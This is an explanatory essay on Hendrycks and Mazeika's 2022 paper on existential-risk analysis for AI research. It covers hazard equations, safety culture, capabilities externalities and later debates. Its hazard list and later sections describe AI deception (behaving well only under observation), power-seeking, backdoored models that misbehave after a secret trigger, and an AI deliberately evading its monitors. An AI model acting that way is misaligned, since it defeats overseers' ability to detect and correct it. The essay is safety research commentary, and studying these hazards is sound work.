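# "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" (2022) by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika

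## What is the paper, and why was it written?

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, is a guide that helps machine-learning researchers judge whether their work makes an existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence more or less likely. An existential risk, or x-risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Most of the guide's tools come from hazard analysis, which engineers in industries such as chemicals and aviation use to find dangers before they cause accidents. Hendrycks and Mazeika posted the first version on 13 June 2022 and had posted a seventh by 20 September.

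The main text is short, with three sections between the introduction and conclusion, each on a narrower question than the last. The first is about how to make systems safer in general. In it, Hendrycks and Mazeika review general concepts, including safety culture and an equation that breaks a risk into parts. The second is about how to make future systems safer when nobody has them to test yet. The third is about how to make future AI systems safer, given that research meant to improve safety may also make models more capable. Each section ends with the same worked example, anomaly detection, which means recognising inputs or behaviour unlike what a system has encountered before.

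In the appendices, which are much longer than the main text, Hendrycks and Mazeika expand on eight hazards, describe twelve research problems, and provide a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, with five completed examples. They also argue for empirical research over more abstract approaches to safety. The paper contains no experimental results apart from one plot of image classifiers' accuracy against their anomaly-detection scores. Hendrycks and Mazeika rely instead on argument and on analogies with other industries.

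### The authors' earlier work

In 2022 Hendrycks was in the last year of his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mazeika was at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Hendrycks had gone into AI research to reduce x-risk, and much of the work he and Mazeika did before the paper was about how neural networks fail on unfamiliar data. *Dan Hendrycks*, a profile by the funder Schmidt Sciences, credits him with the main baseline for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data.

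That baseline comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). An image classifier trained on ten kinds of object will label an eleventh kind as one of the ten. But it also assigns a probability to each class, and Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the highest of these probabilities tends to be larger for correctly classified inputs than for misclassified ones or inputs of a kind the classifier wasn't trained on. A threshold on the highest probability is therefore a crude way to flag likely mistakes and unfamiliar inputs.

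Three years later, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C, a standard test of how well classifiers handle degraded images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, they reported negligible change in relative robustness between AlexNet, an early deep network, and the later ResNet models, so progress on ordinary images had not brought a matching gain on degraded ones.

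The two authors of the x-risk guide had already worked together on anomaly detection. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took a trained classifier and trained it a little further on two things at once: its usual labelled images, and a large, varied collection of unrelated ones. The quantity to minimise was

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{in}}[-\log f_y(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{out}}[H(U; f(x'))]$$

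The first term is the ordinary penalty for giving the right label *y* too low a probability. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability on an unrelated image *x'*, which indicates maximum uncertainty. The weight λ, 0.5 for images, sets how much the second term counts.

The outliers used in training did not overlap with those used in testing, so memorising them could not explain the gains. The researchers set the detector to catch 95% of anomalies and measured the share of ordinary images it wrongly flagged. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, that share fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 62.7% to 38.5%, which would still leave many false alarms for someone to check.

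They also chose λ so that accuracy on the original task hardly changed. By 2018, then, Hendrycks and Mazeika had a case in which a safety metric improved while ordinary performance stayed about the same, and in 2022 they made anomaly detection their running example. The example comes from their own speciality and favors their thesis, and other safety problems may be harder to separate from ordinary performance.

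Hendrycks went on to direct the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation. He and Mazeika still publish together. CAIS's *AI Safety Research* lists them both on a May 2026 paper about AI deterrence.

### The gap they saw

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that much AI safety research is motivated by reducing x-risk. Yet they thought the literature lacked a grounded discussion of risk and relied on "a form of inchoate hazard analysis", in which researchers imagined a disaster, looked for its direct cause and proposed a fix. Other industries had learned over decades that accidents also result from budgets, incentives, deadlines and habits, and Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted AI researchers to use that knowledge instead of improvising their own.

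Hendrycks and Mazeika did not survey the literature to support the complaint. The two sentences that state it contain one citation, to an earlier paper by Hendrycks, which supports the point about motive. The charge that the analysis was inchoate rests on the judgement of two people who knew the field well. A reader who thought existing work on AI risk was already careful would find little in the introduction to change their mind.

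Hendrycks and Mazeika took their definition of x-risk from existing work, including Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. The important condition is that the loss is permanent. They use "tail risk" for any low-probability risk that can have large consequences. A pandemic or a financial crash may qualify without being existential, because people recover. Extinction is the obvious existential case, but a future in which everyone survives under a regime that nobody can ever remove would also count. Because the loss is permanent, people would have no chance to learn from the first failure.

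Hendrycks and Mazeika use "general capabilities" to mean things such as a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its decision-making in typical environments and its reasoning on typical problems. They exclude the set of all mathematically definable tasks, citing the no free lunch theorem, under which no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. The definition depends heavily on the word "typical", which they don't define precisely. A task that only specialists cared about in 2022 could become typical a few years later, and this would change which skills count as safety skills and which as general ones.

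Hendrycks and Mazeika define "strong AI" only in the paper's last appendix, where they treat it as a synonym for "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "human-level AI". They are not referring to the philosophical claim, sometimes also called "strong AI", that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. Some of their worries concern machines more powerful than people, which is a higher bar than human level, and their usage blurs that difference.

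### Two forerunners and two audiences

For the motive of safety research, Hendrycks and Mazeika cited *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), an earlier paper by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues that barely mentioned x-risk. It set out a research agenda for academics and argued for it with accidents familiar to engineers, such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. Hendrycks explained this strategy in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on AI alignment. He and his coauthors had avoided the term "AGI" so as not to alienate readers, and had kept x-risks implicit or used the phrase "permanent catastrophe". He wanted more than a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety, and thought interesting problems and professional prestige would attract more of them than philosophical argument would.

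The x-risk guide takes its four research areas from the 2021 paper. Robustness research helps systems withstand hazards such as deliberate attacks and unusual events. For example, a self-driving car should not obey a stop sign printed on a shirt. Monitoring research helps people identify hazards, such as a hidden "backdoor" that makes a face-recognition lock admit anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Alignment research tries to make the models themselves less hazardous by giving them better goals. Systemic safety covers the wider setting in which people run AI, including defence against cyberattacks and better decisions by political leaders.

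This idea of safety was broader than that of the field's best-known earlier agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which used a hypothetical cleaning robot as its example. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), the 2016 agenda dealt more directly with alignment and robustness, while the 2021 agenda added monitoring and systemic effects. The borders between the four areas have shifted slightly. Honesty came under monitoring in 2021 because honest outputs help a human overseer, but by 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika counted dishonesty among the hazards that alignment research should reduce.

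The second forerunner was Pragmatic AI Safety, a series of online posts that Thomas Woodside and Hendrycks wrote in 2022 for the alignment community, a loose network of researchers who already worried about x-risk and were trying to make advanced AI pursue the goals people intend. Woodside and Hendrycks urged this community to set measurable goals and run fast experiments, as machine-learning researchers do, to avoid advancing general capabilities in the name of safety, and to pay attention to institutions as well as algorithms. They offered this approach as a complement to existing work, though they said bluntly that they thought the more mathematical strands had made little progress.

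*Open problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022), the fifth post, went up on 10 June, three days before the x-risk guide. Woodside and Hendrycks explained that much of the academic audience for the 2021 paper would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, and they restated that paper's open problems in terms of existential risk. Some of the post's wording reappears almost unchanged in the guide's second appendix. The guide leaves out the "Criticisms" listed under the problems in the post. In one of these, for example, Woodside and Hendrycks ask what military would want models trained to avoid gaining power.

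The guide openly raised x-risk from AI with machine-learning researchers, a subject Hendrycks had kept in the background a year earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika introduced it gently, describing this risk as "often thought low probability" and mentioning single-digit percentage estimates for the next century, citing a report by Joseph Carlsmith and a survey of AI experts. They argued that a small chance of an enormous loss still deserves preparation, as COVID-19 had shown for pandemics.

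It is hard to tell how far this caution reflected Hendrycks and Mazeika's own views. The figures were other people's, and Hendrycks had already said that he chose his words in 2021 with sceptical readers in mind. He was much less guarded in a later interview, AI2050's *Community Perspective*, where he said he thought mass automation within 20 years was more likely than not, and that humans would probably not control all influential AI systems by then. He may have changed his mind as the technology advanced. The guide's argument holds either way, since it requires only that the risk is worth analysing.

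### Eight speculative hazards

Hendrycks and Mazeika define a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm. They list eight hazards and failure modes that could contribute to x-risk from strong AI, and label all of them speculative.

- *Weaponization.* People could use AI for automated cyberattacks or to design new weapons. One malicious actor might be enough, and stealing a powerful system could be a matter of copying files.
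- *Enfeeblement.* If people delegate more and more to machines, know-how erodes until humanity can no longer govern itself. The authors compare the film *WALL-E*.
- *Eroded epistemics.* Floods of disinformation tailored to each person, or highly persuasive AI arguments, could damage a society's ability to reason together.
- *Proxy misspecification.* Developers have to give a system a measurable goal, which may be a poor stand-in for what people value. Time spent watching videos is a present-day case; a powerful optimiser could push such a stand-in to a disastrous extreme.
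- *Value lock-in.* AI could entrench the values of a small group for good, for instance through pervasive surveillance and censorship.
- *Emergent functionality.* New abilities or goals may appear that the designers did not foresee, perhaps only after release.
- *Deception.* Misleading an overseer can be an efficient way to win approval. Volkswagen programmed its engines to cut emissions only during tests, and an AI agent might likewise behave well only under observation.
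- *Power-seeking.* Power is useful for almost any goal, so an agent with many goals to accomplish has a reason to acquire it, and may become harder to control as it does.

The list of risks goes beyond the usual scenario of AI turning against its makers. Weaponization, enfeeblement, eroded epistemics and value lock-in could all come from AI that does exactly what its users ask.

The entries are unevenly supported. For weaponization, Hendrycks and Mazeika could point to published work in which drug-discovery software proposed toxic molecules, though their appendix wrongly attributes this to AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. For power-seeking, they cite a theorem and write that it "has been shown" that agents have incentives to gain power. The theorem is about optimal policies, which are the best possible ways of acting in a simplified mathematical model of decision-making,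 and a trained system need not act optimally. Enfeeblement rests on a conjecture about how economies would respond to cheap machine labour.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also match each hazard to research that might reduce it. For power-seeking, they suggest work on making models averse to power, and for deception, work on honesty. For weaponization, they suggest better cyberdefence, tools to help leaders make good decisions in a crisis, and anomaly detectors that could flag suspicious shipments or misuse of an AI system. They concede that "none of these areas decisively solve the problem". Policy might do more, but they treat it as outside the document's scope.

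## How does the paper analyse risk, and why does safety culture matter to it?

Hendrycks and Mazeika begin with an equation that splits the risk from a given hazard into three parts:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

"Hazard" here covers both how severe a danger is and how common it is. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems are subject to the hazard, and vulnerability is how susceptible they are to its damaging effects. The owners of a chemical plant that might leak can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing.

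Of the four areas of AI safety research, alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, robustness reduces vulnerability, and systemic safety can reduce all three factors in the equation. Monitoring has the least direct effect, because a warning only helps if someone receives it and has the power to act.

The equation is notional. The multiplication signs mean only that the parts interact, and none of the parts has a unit. It is most useful as a reminder of where people can intervene. For example, someone who can't reduce a hazard may still be able to keep others away from it.

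Hendrycks and Mazeika extend the equation by dividing the right-hand side by "ability to cope", meaning the ability to recover from an accident. This makes sense for ordinary accidents, which do less lasting harm in a town with good hospitals. But nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe, so they set this ability to zero and conclude that the risk is "limitlessly great".

Division by zero is undefined, and treating the result as infinite makes the equation useless for comparing x-risks. A danger with a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation and a danger with a one-in-a-billion chance would both have infinite risk, so people need probabilities to rank them. Either risk would still be infinite after researchers had halved the hazard, as if their work had achieved nothing. Treating x-risks as infinite also conflicts with the paper's advice on choosing research problems, which defines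 a problem's importance as the amount of risk that progress would remove.

### Nines of reliability

For probabilities, Hendrycks and Mazeika use a scale from the mathematician Terence Tao. An event with success probability *p* has *k* nines of reliability, where

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

A 90% chance of success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.99% is four. For most products, engineers can stop at some number of nines because people can tolerate the remaining failures. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that x-risk has no such stopping point. They "simplistically" assume that existential catastrophe follows a Poisson process, in which the danger stays the same however long civilisation has lasted. Each extra nine then makes catastrophe ten times less likely and makes civilisation last ten times longer on average, so they conclude that adding nines "does not suffer steeply diminishing returns".

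With a constant chance *p* of surviving each period, the expected number of periods until the catastrophe is 1/(1 − *p*):

| Chance of surviving each period | Nines | Expected periods until catastrophe | Risk removed by the latest nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10 | |
| 99% | 2 | 100 | 9 percentage points |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 | 0.9 percentage points |

The third nine removes only a tenth as much risk as the second, but it adds ten times as many expected periods before failure (900 rather than 90). Whether returns diminish depends on whether risk removed or expected duration matters, and the paper's conclusion needs two assumptions that favour expected duration.

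One assumption is that the danger never goes away. If it instead lasts for a single period, while people learn to build strong AI safely, then one, two or three nines of safety give a 90%, 99% or 99.9% chance of a long future, and the third nine adds only a tenth as much as the second. Dangers from other sources also weaken the conclusion. If wars and pandemics add a separate 1% chance of extinction in every period, a second nine of AI safety raises expected survival from about 9 periods to 50, and a third raises it to 91. A fourth raises it only to 99, and further nines can't raise it above 100.

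The other assumption is that the value of survival grows in proportion to its expected length. For someone who mainly wants people alive now to survive the next period, the second nine raises the chance of survival by 9 percentage points and the third by 0.9. The argument also covers only benefits, and each nine may take more resources to achieve than the one before.

### Why one root cause is not enough

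Older methods of accident analysis trace a chain of events from a root cause to the disaster. Hendrycks and Mazeika think this leaves out too much, and they rely here mostly on two writers. Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* that accidents are inevitable in complex systems because nobody can foresee all the ways the parts will interact. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives an example from the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, in which operators didn't notice that a critical valve was closed because a maintenance tag covered some indicator lights.

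Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats safety as a property of a whole sociotechnical system, which includes managers and regulators as well as machines. She told the trade magazine Control that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because the problem is in the design and in how components interact.

The 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 2,000 people, and the Indian government blamed improper maintenance. But over many years the plant had drifted to the point where almost any change from routine could have caused an accident. Feedback can produce such drift. A team under deadline pressure skips a check and nothing goes wrong, so its managers conclude that the check was unnecessary and skip more of them. An investigator who looks only at the last skipped check will miss how skipping checks became normal.

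Hendrycks and Mazeika list systemic factors, which make failure more or less likely without directly causing it. Competition can push a company to cut corners. A safety team may have too few people or too little computing power. A research field may reward capability gains more than safety work. Designers tend to leave out expensive safety features. Operators who hear too many false alarms stop responding to alarms, which is known as alarm fatigue.

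Safety culture, the attitudes and beliefs about safety among the people who build a system, affects nearly all of these factors. It influences whether an engineer reports a worrying result and whether a manager delays a launch in response. Hendrycks and Mazeika quote Leveson's view that culture is "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents". The quote comes from a workshop presentation, so it is an expert's judgement and not a measured comparison of factors.

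Hendrycks and Mazeika also conclude that researchers shouldn't have to show that every project prevents a particular failure. A good benchmark may reduce risk just by giving many people a safety problem they can work on. That is plausible, but it makes claims of indirect benefit very hard to disprove. Four of the paper's five completed X-Risk Sheets list safety culture as something the research improves, but none of them gives a way to check whether anyone's attitudes changed.

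The paper's running example, anomaly detection, shows how technical and organisational factors depend on each other. A detector that flags strange behaviour in a deployed model can warn operators of new hazards, switch the model to a cautious fallback, and make inspections cheaper. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that better detectors reduce alarm fatigue. If a detector raised as many false alarms as their own 2018 detector did on CIFAR-100, operators would soon learn to ignore them.

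### Design principles, and a quarrel among the sources

Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend several design principles that safety-critical industries share:

- *Redundancy*: similar components back each other up, so that no single failure is fatal.
- *Defence in depth*: several layers of protection make up for each other's weaknesses.
- *Transparency*: people can understand and reason about the system.
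- *Least privilege*: each agent has only the permissions it needs for its task.
- *Loose coupling*: a fault in one part spreads slowly, which gives people time to react.
- *Separation of duties*: nobody can control or misuse the whole system alone.
- *Fail-safes*: when the system fails, it fails gracefully.

Leveson's work supports this list less than the paper suggests, because in the *Control* article she urged industry to move beyond its traditional reliance on redundancy. Running two copies of a model with the same training, for instance, may add little safety, since both will probably make the same mistake.

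Leveson has also criticised other work that Hendrycks and Mazeika use. They cite Perrow, and they borrow several factors from research on high reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run hazardous operations with few accidents. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, faulted both Perrow's school and the high reliability school, partly for confusing reliability with safety. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argued that the conclusions of high reliability research have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite the 2009 article but don't mention the disagreement.

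The distinction between reliability and safety matters for AI because a model that reliably follows instructions will also follow a terrorist's. Nines of reliability can still measure safety if "success" means that no catastrophe occurs, but not if it means only that a component did its job.

### Safety culture inside AI companies

In their 2023 overview for a wide audience, Hendrycks and colleagues listed organisational risk as one of four main sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, an AI race and rogue AIs. They described a strong safety culture as one in which people treat safety as a key objective rather than a constraint on their work, and can raise concerns without fear of retribution.

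Their main historical case is the loss of the Challenger space shuttle in January 1986. The space race had largely died down by then, but NASA's managers wanted to keep up the pace of launches and went ahead despite evidence of potentially fatal flaws. So an organisation can put itself under dangerous pressure without a rival. The overview also gives a smaller example from AI, in which OpenAI researchers accidentally flipped the sign of a model's reward during a code clean-up. The model was being trained to write helpful, uplifting text, but it produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight without anyone stopping it.

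The proposals are much more specific than those of 2022. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to appoint a chief risk officer, set up an internal audit team that reports directly to the board, and hire outsiders to attack their systems. They also want companies to make a positive case for safety before training a model, so that critics don't have to prove danger. They suggest that at least 30% of a company's research scientists should work on safety, though they don't explain how they chose that figure.

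Hendrycks and Mazeika recognise that a company can adopt safety measures and ignore them. In a short story in the overview, a company hires a chief risk officer only to satisfy regulators. The officer objects to a new model, loses the argument twice and resigns. A more agreeable successor approves the launch, and terrorists later use the model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

The evidence that culture prevents disasters is weaker than the examples make it seem. Hendrycks and Mazeika chose famous accidents, and an investigator who already knows that a shuttle exploded will easily find bad attitudes in the period before it. Stronger evidence would come from comparing many organisations, including careless ones that got lucky. It is also unclear how far managers can change a culture on purpose. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from sociotechnical disasters, warns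 against treating culture as an operating system that engineers can install. It argues that culture affects which safety actions people see as possible and legitimate, but people still have to carry them out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors look past a company's written policies and ask whether its people actively search for hidden weaknesses before an incident.

### Preparing for systems that do not exist yet

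Researchers in 2022 had no strong AI to test. Hendrycks and Mazeika pointed out that people often prepare for a future they can't see in detail, as when they save for retirement, and suggested ways for researchers to do the same. The first is to improve the field's understanding and its safety culture.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also advise building safety in early. The designers of many early Internet protocols gave little thought to security, which still causes problems for users. They cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition*, for an estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Adding safety features later costs more and is sometimes impossible.

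The estimate comes from other technologies and counts decisions rather than accidents. "Early" is also hard to define for AI, because companies replace their models far more often than airlines replace aircraft. The point may apply better to the field's habits and standards, which outlast any one model.

Another strategy, which does not require a perfect defence, is to change the costs that future decision-makers will face. If researchers make a safety feature cheaper, a company under pressure is more likely to keep it. Removing vulnerabilities makes attacks more expensive, whether the attackers are people or AI systems.

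Researchers can also prepare for crises. Hendrycks and Mazeika quote the economist Milton Friedman, who said that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". After an AI disaster, regulators could require a simple, well-tested anomaly detector but could do little with an untested blueprint.

The paper recommends weighing importance, neglectedness and tractability together when choosing among problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika limit this advice to individuals deciding where to add their own effort. If a whole research community left the crowded problems, those problems would become neglected.

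### Experiments or theory?

Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to study "microcosms", small present-day problems that share important features with the ones they expect later. For example, a model with a hidden backdoor misbehaves only after a secret trigger, which resembles an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to escape control. They don't want these problems to be as realistic as possible, because nobody can test a problem with too many futuristic features.

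Hendrycks and Mazeika contrast this with work that tries to design a perfectly safe AI in theory. They argue that good ideas are plentiful and that experiments quickly eliminate the ones that don't work. People usually discover the crucial variables in a complex system by working with it, and complex systems that work have grown out of simple ones that worked. They add that theorists aim for zero risk, which no high-risk industry has achieved, and have little influence on the culture of the engineers who will build strong AI. Some of these points rest on maxims about complex systems that the paper quotes without evidence. Hendrycks and Mazeika do count mathematical proofs about real systems as empirical work, though.

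Hendrycks and Mazeika grant abstract research two substantial benefits. It may remain useful if machine learning changes fundamentally, when much of what researchers learned from experiments on today's systems would lose its value. Philosophical work can also clarify goals and reveal failure modes in advance. One of the five papers for which they completed an X-Risk Sheet proves theorems about power-seeking in idealised agents, and they credit it with strengthening the case for taking the problem seriously.

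The alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the main counterargument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a few days before the guide appeared. He argued that researchers normally learn from failure and try again, but the first failure of a sufficiently dangerous AI could kill everyone, so people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". A reader of *Complex Systems for AI Safety [Pragmatic AI Safety #3]*, a post in the companion series, raised the same difficulty and asked why a theory of systems that humans built for humans should apply to superhuman minds.

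Hendrycks and Mazeika could answer that microcosms let people make mistakes that do little harm before the critical attempt. The dispute then depends on whether weak systems have the same flaws as strong ones. If dangerous deception appears only once an AI can get away with it, years of successful experiments may make people wrongly confident. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that theory can do better, because a theorist also can't check a design against a system that doesn't exist. In the *Conclusion* to a chapter on complex systems in his later textbook, Hendrycks again rejects the idea that AI safety is a mathematical puzzle that people can solve once and for all.

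### Do industry's methods work for AI?

Hendrycks and Mazeika write that the concepts they borrow have "withstood the test of time" in dozens of industries. Those industries mostly dealt with machines whose failures engineers could list. In 1975, US nuclear safety analysts published the first large study to break a reactor disaster into smaller failures, assign each a probability and combine the probabilities. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that such methods have limited use for frontier AI. The methods assume analysts can identify most failure modes in advance, but a general-purpose model works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

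*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, proposes a version of the method for AI. Jackson and colleagues describe it as giving broad bands of risk with the assumptions written out, instead of exact probabilities from past failures.

The criticism weakens the systems view less, because that view doesn't depend on a complete list of broken parts. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used Leveson's accident model to trace how people could lose control of systems that contain AI. They called it an open question whether their framework could apply to AGI or superintelligence, and noted that no evidence for this can exist yet.

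Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, came closest to the analysis Hendrycks and Mazeika asked for. They used public documents to model a generic frontier AI company that lets AI agents write its code, and applied three systems-safety methods to the company as well as the AI model.

The documents named no owner for several important duties, including assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting a system. They named someone with authority to expand a deployment but nobody with authority to shrink one. Carlucci and colleagues also described how safeguards that look independent could weaken together. Exceptions to the access rules pile up, staff delete monitoring rules that never catch anything, and reviewers have more code to check in the same hours. Each change is reasonable by itself,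 but all respond to the same pressure for productivity and leave less margin for error.

Tests of the model alone would not reveal any of this, which supports the paper's case for looking at organisations. But the findings are hypotheses about a composite company. A duty with no publicly named owner may have one inside the firm, and Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data to check whether safeguards actually drift. The method behind the drift scenario also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions. An AI that deliberately evaded its monitors would violate that assumption, and such deception is one of the hazards that Hendrycks and Mazeika most want researchers to prevent.

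## Should safety research avoid making AI more capable?

Work meant to make an AI model safer may also make it more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider this problem particular to AI, and the tools they borrowed from other industries don't address it. They start from the claim that intelligence can help or harm safety. A more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes and might help people make wiser decisions, but it could also do more damage if criminals directed it or people lost control of it. They point to the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues: an agent can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind.

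Researchers usually turn a safety goal into a score and try to raise it. But many safety scores rise with general capabilities, so a method can do well on a safety test just by making the model more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this side effect a capabilities externality. Because greater capability can be good or bad for safety, a better safety score doesn't by itself show that total risk has fallen.

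They illustrate the point with a diagram of three models, A, B and C. Suppose that these models, and a fourth called D, had the following scores:

| Model | Safety | General capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 1.20 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 1.17 |

A is the starting point. B and C have the same safety score, but only B is safer relative to its capabilities. We can't tell from the scores whether C is more or less dangerous than A overall.

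Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, which model D does. They also suggest a more cautious standard, under which safety research should avoid capabilities externalities altogether. Only model B meets that standard, even though D has the highest safety score. Most of the later dispute is about research that produces models like D.

The ratio depends on how researchers score the tests. If a harder safety test lowered every model's score by 20 points, A's ratio would be 0.60 and C's would be 0.67, so C would seem to improve the balance. The stricter standard doesn't have this problem, because B gains safety with no change in capabilities however researchers scale the tests.

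### Safety goals that bring capabilities with them

Some methods for making models more capable also make them safer. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large general dataset before its main task, makes models both more accurate and more robust. An agent that understands the world better is less likely to cause harm by accident and is also better at achieving its goals.

Pursuing safety goals can also make AI more capable, and the main example is training on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. When the task is summarising a text or writing code, people prefer the work of a smarter model, so the training rewards general competence. Companies had long used similar feedback to improve search and advertising. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather have models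 learn lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge. They acknowledge that their objection depends on which preferences the ratings record. If people rate whether an answer would help a poisoner, for example, the training rewards something other than competence.

Truthfulness is a mixed goal too, and Hendrycks and Mazeika divide it into accuracy, calibration and honesty. An accurate model has correct beliefs. A calibrated model reports its beliefs with the right confidence, so that things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. An honest model reports what it internally represents as true. A model can be honest and well calibrated while knowing very little. Accuracy is a general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

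The paper's only plot shows the same problem in anomaly detection. It compares image classifiers by their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and by their AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random anomaly as stranger than a random ordinary image (guessing gives 50%). More accurate classifiers tend to be better detectors, so a researcher can improve detection by building a better classifier and moving along the trend line. A method aimed at anomaly detection itself can land above the line, with a better detection score than its accuracy predicts.

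In their companion posts, Woodside and Hendrycks extended the trend line and found that a classifier with perfect accuracy would still have an AUROC of only about 88%, which means it would rank roughly one in eight pairs of images in the wrong order. Capability gains would therefore not be enough to solve this problem, and researchers need methods that raise AUROC at a given level of accuracy. The plot is good evidence that a model can become more capable without becoming correspondingly safer, at least in anomaly detection.

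### Stronger models and well-meaning labs

Some researchers argue that they need models with better reasoning before they can study certain long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require such models. They add that other people are already advancing capabilities, so safety researchers can wait and study the results. Woodside and Hendrycks allow an exception if safety progress ever becomes impossible without capability gains.

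If so many people are advancing capabilities that safety researchers needn't help, as this reply claims, then a small accidental contribution from safety researchers also makes little difference. Critics of the stricter standard later relied on this point.

Another objection is that a lab with good motives should race ahead to build strong AI before less careful rivals do. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider it "highly dubious" that any lab could reliably keep a large lead. They add that even if one could, putting more resources into safety research might reduce risk more than racing would. They don't estimate either benefit, so they give a reason to doubt the racing strategy but don't refute it.

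Hendrycks and Mazeika also consider the worry that safety work creates false confidence and leads companies to release models sooner. They reply that many companies in 2022 had no safety research team at all, and that false confidence was something to guard against in future.

### Christiano's objection

In January 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an interviewer that capabilities and alignment research are "almost the same thing". *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, brought the remark to alignment researchers' attention and led to an exchange between Hendrycks and Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI.

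Christiano rejected Altman's view as applied to the risk that concerned Christiano most, an AI that tries to cause harm. He argued that the important thing is how safe AI is when it reaches a given level of capability, and that reaching that level sooner doesn't help. He also thought safety researchers shouldn't hurry to build larger models just to study problems earlier, since they could do most of that work later. On both points he was close to Hendrycks and Mazeika. But he thought that avoiding all safety work that also makes AI more capable would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays in AI progress.

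He preferred 10 units of safety progress with 1 unit of capabilities progress to 1 unit of safety progress with none, where a unit is whatever takes a similar amount of labour to discover. He proposed to value research roughly as

$$\text{safety progress} - X \times \text{acceleration of AI}$$

where *X* is the harm from a unit of acceleration. The mixed project is then worth 10 − *X* and the pure one is worth 1, so his preference holds when *X* is below 9. Hendrycks and Mazeika's ratio can agree with him. Adding his units to model A gives 60/51, or 1.18, for the mixed project and 51/50, or 1.02, for the pure one. It is the stricter standard that rules the mixed project out.

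Hendrycks replied that improving the ratio is the underlying goal but a poor working rule. Researchers are unsure what effects their work will have, and competition and large rewards push them towards more powerful models. If they allow themselves to trade safety against capabilities, they will find reasons to justify each trade. He therefore wanted them to aim for minimal externalities, while accepting that they wouldn't always succeed. According to a comment on *A note about differential technological development*, the temptation is hard to resist because most of the ways research might help alignment haven't happened yet, so people can reach whatever conclusion they like about their own work.

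Christiano answered that the question should be quantitative, and that he hadn't seen reasonable estimates to support so much emphasis on externalities. Another critic compared the strict standard to requiring renewable-energy researchers to show that their research emits no carbon.

Hendrycks and Christiano also disagreed about which fields have externalities. Hendrycks said that transparency, honesty, anomaly detection and most work on resisting deliberate attacks improve safety without raising ordinary accuracy. Christiano replied that companies hold back from using AI because models are unreliable and state falsehoods confidently, so fixing those faults makes AI more valuable. Hendrycks didn't count commercial value as a general capability, and he thought researchers should judge each field by its measured results. He wrote that safety researchers should move to something else if work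 on resisting attacks ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy.

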